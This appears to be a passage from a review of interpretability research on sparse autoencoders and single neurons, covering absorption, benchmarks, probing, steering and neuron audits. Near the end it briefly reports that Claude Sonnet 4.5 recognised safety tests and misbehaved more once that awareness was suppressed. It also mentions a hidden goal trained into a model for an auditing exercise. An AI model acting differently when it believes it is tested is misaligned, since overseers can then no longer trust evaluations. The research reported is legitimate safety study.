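If larger SAEs only split broad latents into narrower ones, like Bricken and colleagues' many latents for "the", an SAE's size would only determine how finely it divides the same features. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improved, the latent represented something the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, so the reconstruction now included it twice.

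They found many latents of both kinds. The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", and the SAE with 768 latents had nothing similar. On text that activated this latent, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. Small SAEs therefore lack latents for some features that larger ones capture.

Large dictionaries may contain latents that combine simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents represents a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, even though the nine latents contain no new information.

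To look for compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 latent directions of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 units. It divided the latent for Albert Einstein into units for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The decomposition is partial, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and it does not show that GPT-2 assembles Einstein from these parts. But the parts resembled the latents of smaller SAEs, as one would expect if large SAEs contain compounds.

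Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there are basic features to find. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, and prove that an SAE with suitable sparsity then recovers the most common of these features first and adds rarer ones as it grows. Latents from a small SAE should therefore reappear in all larger ones. In SAEs for two embedding models, about 70% of the latents in an SAE of size 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE up to size 131,072. SAEs trained on different kinds of text also shared 26% to 59% of their latents.

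The results are impressive, since the theory could easily have failed the test. But they come from models that turn a whole text into one vector, and may not hold inside a model that generates text. The theory also assumes that features combine freely, in varying strengths. In the example of the blue square, one latent can replace two only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. Where the model's features occur in fixed combinations, the theorem doesn't rule out compounds. How often this happens in a language model is an empirical question.

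### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a failure that is harder to notice than splitting. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, so anyone who read its examples would label it a "starts with S" feature. But it is inactive on "short", even though Gemma 2 2B can spell the word and a linear probe on the same activations correctly classifies it as starting with S.

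This gap lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by the direction s and the word "short" by the direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector for "short" is then s + t. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both at a value of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. But the second latent could have the direction (s + t)/√2. At a value of √2, it reconstructs the vector by itself, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. If the penalty counts active latents, it falls from 2λ to λ. The reconstruction is still perfect, as long as the first latent is inactive on "short" and active on "sun" and "sea".

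Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, because the latent for "short" has absorbed part of the more general feature. It works because "short" always begins with the letter S. If t sometimes occurred without s, the combined latent would reconstruct those vectors wrongly. In an artificial dataset with four independent features, the SAE recovered all four, but absorption appeared when the researchers made one feature occur only with another.

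The researchers also confirmed it in Gemma. On the word "short", latent 6510 was inactive, and a latent for that word, number 1085, was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as 6510's was, but it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but it had hardly any effect when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent.

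They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger or sparser ones. This is a serious problem for using a latent to detect something like deception, because its label doesn't show which cases it misses. In a circuit, a step that looks like one feature may need a long list of word-specific latents. The experiment is also good evidence that Gemma has a direction for "starts with S" and uses it. A probe trained on labels found that direction, which was simpler than the SAE's description of it.

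Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, try to remove the reward for absorption. As *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, they train several SAEs of increasing size at once, each of which has to rebuild the activation vector using only the first m latents of the same list:

loss = Σ ‖x − x′(m)‖² + sparsity penalty, summed over the sizes m

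Suppose the smallest SAE has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". It can reconstruct the s in s + t only if the "starts with S" latent is active, so leaving that latent inactive would now increase the loss. According to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), the design encourages early latents to represent general features and later ones to specialise, and it reduces absorption. The design can't rule out absorption between two latents that are added at the same SAE size, and it doesn't specifically address the choice of starting weights.

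Peng and colleagues predict that size alone should eventually reduce absorption, because a large enough SAE with the right sparsity has room for both the general feature and the specific one. They tested this on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and recovery was best at every level with 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases a general feature disappeared as the SAE grew and later returned. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and they doubt that changing the size or sparsity can solve it. The two studies used different kinds of models, so it is unclear whether general features would return in Gemma.

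### Random networks and random directions

Researchers who can't check latents against a list of true features usually rely on scores, which need a baseline, just as probes needed control tasks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new excerpts.

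In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Reconstruction scores for trained and random weights were often similar too. One reason may be that a network with random weights still turns the same token into similar vectors, which leads to single-word latents that are easy to describe, as in Bricken and colleagues' test with shuffled weights.

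Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the SAE latents of trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each one. The latents of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those of random models remained tied to one or a few. A trained Transformer evidently has more abstract features, but the standard scores don't reflect this difference.

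Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later randomised the SAE instead of the language model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B. One version kept the latents' directions fixed at random values, and another kept the encoder weights fixed at random values. A third let the directions change, but only within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting values. This third version did nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. The descriptions of its latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and it was equally good at changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

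It is a weak baseline, though, because its directions are far from random. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02, but a latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a learned direction. The versions with fully random parts are more informative, and they did clearly worse on some tests. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to about 0.6. But when a classifier could use only the best single latent for a concept, fixed random directions reached 0.70, the same as a trained SAE. With so many latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance, so finding a match is poor evidence that the SAE has learned the concept.

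Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four types of SAE they tested explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three types, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7% to 9%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common, much as one would expect from Peng and colleagues' theory. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, so the experiment did not test the hierarchies that Matryoshka SAEs are designed for. But it does show that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

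### What the reconstruction leaves out

With real activations, part of what an SAE misses appears as reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues estimated that replacing GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstructions raises the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a small error is equivalent to a large reduction in compute. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, for example, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. The comparison is still useful because developers train larger models to get these small improvements in loss, which may well bring the abilities that most need explaining.

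*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation vector can predict part of an SAE's error, so the error may matter more for explanation than random noise would. The paper suggests that this predictable part consists mostly of features the SAE hasn't learned yet, together with a dense component that isn't a sum of a few directions. This would explain why the predictable share is smaller in larger SAEs, which have learned more features. The rest of the error seems to come mostly from mistakes that the SAE itself introduces. A larger dictionary would probably capture more of the missing features, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the dense component or the SAE's own mistakes.

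### Days of the week and the idea of a dictionary

Some features may not fit into a list of single directions at all. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months too. A circle suits calculations that wrap around. If day k has the coordinates

(cos(360° · k/7), sin(360° · k/7))

then going two days ahead is a rotation by about 103°, and the same rotation takes Monday to Wednesday and Saturday to Monday. The study reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with days and months. An SAE can have a latent for each weekday and reconstruct the vectors well, but a list of seven latents doesn't show that they form a circle, which is what the calculation depends on. SAEs did help to find the circles, once the researchers looked at groups of latents together.

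The circle is now in dispute. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether activations that lie between two weekdays represent positions on a ring or whether the surrounding text has only shifted them. To distinguish these explanations, the study took web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced that word with each of the seven days. As its title indicates, it favours seven separate spokes. An SAE would represent spokes more easily than a ring, but researchers would still need to study the days' shared subspace as a whole.

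A more general objection is that a model's activations may not be built from a dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose point out that the hope of listing all of a model's features assumes there is one objective way to decompose its activations. They prefer to see feature discovery as a search for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can be subdivided. An SAE can't test whether a single objective decomposition exists, because it returns a dictionary for any vectors it receives, including those from a random network.

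An SAE is also trained without regard to how the model later uses the activations. If two models had identical activations at layer 12 but used them in entirely different ways in later layers, the same SAE would fit both equally well. Interventions do test how the model uses activations, but they usually test the effect of a sum of directions, not the way an SAE has divided that sum into latents. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California, a dictionary with different latents could have produced the same effect, as long as those latents added up to the same vector.

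## Do sparse features beat simpler tools?

There is no list of true features to check SAEs against, so several groups tested them indirectly in early 2025. If latents correspond to concepts a model uses, they should help people detect those concepts in the activations or change what the model writes. Researchers can score both tasks without a theory of features and compare SAEs with simpler methods. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published their results in March 2025, reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make something new possible.

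### Probes made of latents

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on SAE latents. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation vector, so with little training data it can easily pick up accidental patterns. A probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less prone to this. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, and ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a linear classifier on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, that used the ordinary activation vectors.

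Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test result will sometimes see an SAE win by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to pick the best method for each task, then compared test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly. They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer rare, or mislabeling up to half of the examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

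They also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, which its label gave no reason to expect.

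An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. It used each latent's highest value in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When they switched to the highest value, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers let these probes learn which tokens to draw on, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project, describes this as a recurring pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared when the team looked hard for a strong baseline.

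Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, so the study can't show that latents fail to match those features.

### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose one task of practical importance, detecting when a user asks a chatbot for something harmful. They trained probes for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B on about 4,000 prompts, some with added text meant to trick the model into complying. The final test used other collections of prompts, new tricks, and prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

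An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts, although the researchers had expected sparse probes to do best on them. The best single latent did not fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents did, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the final test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

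One cause was that the SAE's reconstruction left out some information. A linear probe trained on the original SAE's reconstructed vectors lost only 0.002 in AUC on familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 on new ones. Smith and colleagues could not tell how much of the result this explained. Perhaps "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few features, in which case a perfect SAE might have failed as well. The linear probe was also hard to beat because it left almost no room for improvement.

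The SAE also helped the linear probe by exposing a flaw in the data. Early on, one of the best latents for telling harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, and doubts it would have noticed this one with linear probes alone.

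After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs lower priority. It no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though it did not call them useless.

### Steering against a prompt

Anthropic's Golden Gate demonstration didn't compare its latent with other ways of steering. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared latents with other methods in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts at each of four places across two Gemma 2 chat models. They took the concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and had GPT-4o mini write training examples for each concept.

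The simplest rival that works on activations, difference in means, needs no training beyond two averages:

w = (average x with the concept) − (average x without it)

x′ = x + α · w

Here x is an activation vector, w is the concept's direction, and α is the steering strength. Detecting the concept means measuring how far x points along w.

For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. In a later experiment with the same scoring, a model steered towards "alcohol" correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. It got 2 points for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5.

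The table gives averages over the four places. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method, which learns from labelled examples one direction for both tasks.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
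| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than steering with a latent. Even counting words detected concepts about as well as the best-chosen latents did, which suggests that many of the concepts were tied to particular words.

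The two SAE rows show that many of the labels were bad. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results partly reflect the automatic labelling. But the latents chosen this way were no better for steering. The linear probe was also among the best methods for detection, but it steered worse than the SAEs. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poor for steering, much as probe accuracy in BERT did not predict the damage from removing a property.

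### The case for choosing better latents

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) used this difference between reading and writing to defend SAEs. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, they gave each latent an input score for how well its activations match the words it promotes, and an output score for how strongly those words appear when someone steers with it. Latents with a high output score steered much better, while those with only a high input score were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept.

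Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) then replied directly to AxBench in *Steering LLMs?*. They replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their own posts. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for the tag that this share best predicted. In scoring the predictions, they heavily penalised latents that were active on posts without the tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with a low output score, kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag, and used the latents in those pairs to steer Gemma 2 9B.

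On several of the 11 forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Latents chosen at random, with their old labels, did about as badly as AxBench had reported, so the improvement came from better selection and labelling. Most of the improvement remained when Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score. So the latents that best matched a tag in ordinary posts also tended to produce text on that topic, which is good evidence that these labels describe more than a correlation.

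The result does not overturn AxBench as a whole. Prompting still did better overall, and the method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. The researchers also kept only the most promising latents, whereas a user normally starts with a concept, which the SAE may not contain. They compared their scores with AxBench's published LoRA scores, which are for different concepts. Prompting improved with the simpler tags, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful for checking labels than for commercial products.

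It is still unclear how best to select latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing those with the highest statistical scores is not the best method. Latents whose directions resemble a probe's steered about equally well, so the paper suggests including several related latents that a large SAE has split apart.

### Do better scores mean better SAEs?

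Until 2025, researchers mostly improved SAEs by lowering the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also made SAEs more useful. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and scored them on eight measures. One measure starts with a classifier that is supposed to recognise professions but has also learned to rely on gender. If a few latents isolate gender, setting them to zero should make the classifier better at recognising professions. Another measures how well SAEs can be used to change one fact about a city without changing others.

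Better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on such tasks. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and scores for automatic descriptions, but for most types of SAE they made absorption worse and concepts harder to isolate. Karvonen and colleagues also note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks.

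Some of the practical measures were unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the tests with different random seeds, followed SAEs through training, and used artificial activations with known features. Two measures failed badly, including the one with the biased classifier. When 500 latents were removed, both measures gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. Matryoshka SAEs had come first on five measures, including these two, so the Matryoshka SAEs' lead is less certain, though their advantage on absorption does not depend on either measure. The most reliable measure used the 113 datasets assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues, and even it could barely distinguish similar SAEs.

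### Known and unknown concepts

In most of these comparisons, the researchers knew what they were looking for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that this explains most of the negative results. In detection and steering, someone supplies the concept and can then collect examples of it to train a supervised method. Discovery means finding a concept that nobody has specified, and an SAE offers thousands of candidates to check. For example, a hospital might want to know which properties of patients' notes predict a bad outcome, or an auditor might want to know which unsuspected property of a job application biases a model.

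The question-mark latent is a small example of such a discovery. Google DeepMind's researchers also credit SAEs with helping to reveal that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a hidden goal from a model. One group of researchers had trained the goal into the model, and others tried to find it without knowing what it was.

Discovery needs baselines too. In the hidden-goal exercise, semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, also worked well. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that disagreed with many labels in CoLA, a standard collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. By the majority vote of three language models, about 25% of a sample of its labels were wrong. But the researchers found the same problem by looking at the sentences where an ordinary logistic regression disagreed with the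 labels. The latent classified the mislabelled sentences considerably better than the regression did, though this advantage was shown on only one dataset. SAEs also list many separate properties at once, while a probe gives a single direction that someone still has to interpret. The argument for using SAEs for discovery is therefore plausible, but it rests on fewer controlled comparisons than the argument against using them for known concepts.

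Ironically, sparse features now had to beat the supervised probe. The usual objections to probing are that a high score doesn't prove that the model uses the information, and that someone has to choose the labels. These matter little to someone who wants to flag harmful requests. They already know which label they want, and the probe only has to work on new prompts, whether or not the model itself relies on the same direction. The objections do matter when someone uses the probe to explain why the model complied with a request.

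### Disagreement about what to do next

In December 2025, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda went beyond lowering the priority of SAEs and announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its near-term aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said the team would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods before complex ones. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving reconstruction scores, because this had taught it little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable.

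Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehaviour on existing safety tests, partly because it often recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. According to the post, side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out in such experiments. If the result holds, people can make good use of a model's internals while understanding very little of them.

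The team still regards full reverse engineering as one reasonable bet among several, but also wants to judge it by its results on tasks. This position depends on the team's priorities of safety and results within about ten years. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

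Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic had already argued that interpretability researchers should be free to explore and describe what they find without having to improve a benchmark score, because they are still working out the field's basic questions. They worried that fixed measures could limit researchers to refining their present ideas. The years spent on reconstruction error support this worry, but they also show that researchers can settle on a poor measure without pressure from an outside benchmark.

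Christopher Potts, who worked on AxBench, criticises the field for moving too abruptly both towards SAEs and away from them. In August 2024, Potts warned that no record of empirical successes justified concentrating on one method. Negative results from outsiders then had little effect, and opinion shifted only when influential supporters of SAEs expressed doubts. Potts thinks the shift went too far, since a tool that is bad at some tasks may be good at others, and researchers had spent only about four years on full reverse engineering, which might need forty. Potts has some sympathy for open-ended research but thinks doing without benchmarks is dangerous, because well-known groups get attention for whatever they do, while a newcomer with an unusual idea has no accepted way to show that it works.

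## Are single neurons readable after all?

SAEs rest on the premise that a model's own neurons are too tangled to interpret one by one. Much of the evidence for this came from small or older models, such as GPT-2 and the one-layer Transformer whose median neuron Bricken and colleagues rated 0 out of 14. In 2026 several groups re-examined neurons in newer models and found many easier to interpret than expected. If these findings hold up, researchers could explain a model through its own neurons, without a second network that may introduce patterns of its own.

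### Neurons with a gate

A neuron in GPT-2 computes one number from the incoming vector and applies a nonlinear function to it. Newer models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3 have gated neurons, of a type known as SwiGLU, which compute two numbers and multiply them:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP block, and g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights. SiLU(z) is z · σ(z), where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g · x determines whether the gate is open.

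If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, SiLU gives 2.86 and the neuron's value is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the value is −5.7. But if g · x is −3, SiLU gives −0.14, and the neuron's value is close to zero whether u · x is 2 or −2.

Like any other neuron, it then adds a · w to the residual stream, where w is its fixed output vector from the block's second matrix, the down-projection. When a is negative, the neuron subtracts w. Researchers often interpret the positive and negative values separately, as the neuron's two poles. Gemma 2B also has gated neurons, and its neuron 2069 has one pole for plural subjects and one for singular.

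### Agreement circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues at Transluce looked for agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. They largely followed Marks and colleagues' procedure, ranking the units by their effect on the verb in 300 sentence pairs, then measuring faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

Earlier comparisons of this kind had treated the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the down-projection, as neurons, which partly explains why they favoured SAEs. If only one neuron is active, with a value of 2 and an output vector of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the block's output is (1, 1, 1, 1). Describing this output takes four coordinates but only one neuron. An SAE trained on the outputs could also describe it with one latent, by learning the direction of the neuron's output vector.

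In Llama 3.1 8B, the MLP output has 4,096 coordinates. Like the axes of the residual stream, they have no special status, so the earlier studies had in effect compared SAEs with an arbitrary set of axes. When Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' values from before the down-projection, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits, and a better way of ranking the units closed this gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value in small steps from what it was in "The parent" to what it was in "The parents" and averages the gradients along the way. This is slow, and the estimates are noisy in deep models. The alternative, RelP, fixes the model's nonlinear parts for each sentence, much as attribution graphs do, and needs only one gradient:

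score = (value in this sentence − value in the paired sentence) × gradient

With this ranking, about 200 neurons, each counted once for every token where it matters, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, on a par with SAE latents. RelP served only to choose the neurons, and the tests ran on the unmodified model. Results for two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion. Neurons also have the advantage of reproducing the block's output exactly, whereas the SAE circuits could include the SAE's unexplained error as a unit.

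A list of 200 neurons still doesn't explain agreement, because it leaves out the attention heads, which have to bring the subject's number to the verb. The connections between neurons also far outnumber the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment without transcoders. They used RelP to pick out 257 neurons, then selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups that matched the ones in Claude, including groups for Texas and for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the value of a single neuron in layer 23 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

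This is good evidence that some neurons carry out recognisable steps. It is weaker evidence about how readable neurons are in general, because the researchers chose these 23 because of their descriptions. Even among them, one neuron in the group that promotes "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'".

### One main job

In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier studied neurons in image models with Olah, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

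The 90% figure depends on where the auditor sets the threshold for weak activations. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak responses makes its job look broader. The auditor also has to decide what counts as one job, for example when a neuron responds to closely related idioms in two languages. The tools can make mistakes too. One tool used only the preceding text and labeled the Titanic neuron as having unrelated jobs, but in many of those passages the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to follow. Cammarata advises against treating the number as precise.

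Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts responding to a related case, then to something related to that case. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things. Under superposition, by contrast, features share a neuron because they rarely interfere, so they may have nothing in common.

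The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version.

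An ingenious person can find a link between almost any two things, so an after-the-fact explanation such as the V shape is weak evidence. Watching neurons develop is a better test, because recursive generalisation predicts that a neuron gains new functions one at a time, each close to an earlier one. Cammarata reports seeing this pattern in every case examined so far, including the messy neurons of the original InceptionV1. In a stricter test, people who don't know the theory would predict a neuron's next function.

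Some readers saw the essay as a historic result, while Christopher Potts called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture of interpretability much.

### Testing the descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more systematic evidence in November. Cammarata is a co-author, so this is not an independent check of the essay. The study examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This model also has a shared expert that processes every token.

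The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts of each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If loss were proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, as in the earlier example, training the model with a little over half the compute would raise the loss by the same amount. So the weak activations contribute something, but far less than you would expect from how many there are. This partly justifies Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations.

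Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does when it is strongly active. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, and grouped contexts with similar connections into "modes". Contexts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in each. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

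Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and described them in plain language. The researchers gave these descriptions to another model and tested what it could do with them:

- It judged with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
- It predicted activations token by token. For strong activations, its predictions were good enough to undo 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
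- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the easiest to pass, because a description like "sports" might be enough to tell a passage about a football injury from random text, even if the neuron responds only to injuries. The second is harder because the predictions have to be useful to the rest of the model. The third provides a different kind of evidence, since a badly mistaken description would be unlikely to yield record activations. All three go beyond the lists of top examples that misled people about BERT. But the second and third mainly test strong activations, so the descriptions may be much less accurate for weak ones.

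### What a neuron adds

Unrelated inputs can also activate the same neuron because they call for the same output. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 2760 in layer 28 promotes the word "John" in response to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and to one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is easy to describe. An automatic description of the texts that activate it didn't include the name John.

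This example comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This figure isn't comparable with Cammarata's 90% because it measures only what a neuron adds, so the John neuron would pass this test however many topics activate it.

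Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other reasons why researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons. One was that the same direction might mean different things in different layers, so each layer would need its own interpretation. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The other was that models seem to spread each fact over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Researchers may therefore be able to read how a model recalls a fact even though no single neuron stores it.

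*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Its method selects neurons for a concept using the passages that activate them most, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they promote, and it needs no training or labelled examples. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had also done worse than trained classifiers at such tasks. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

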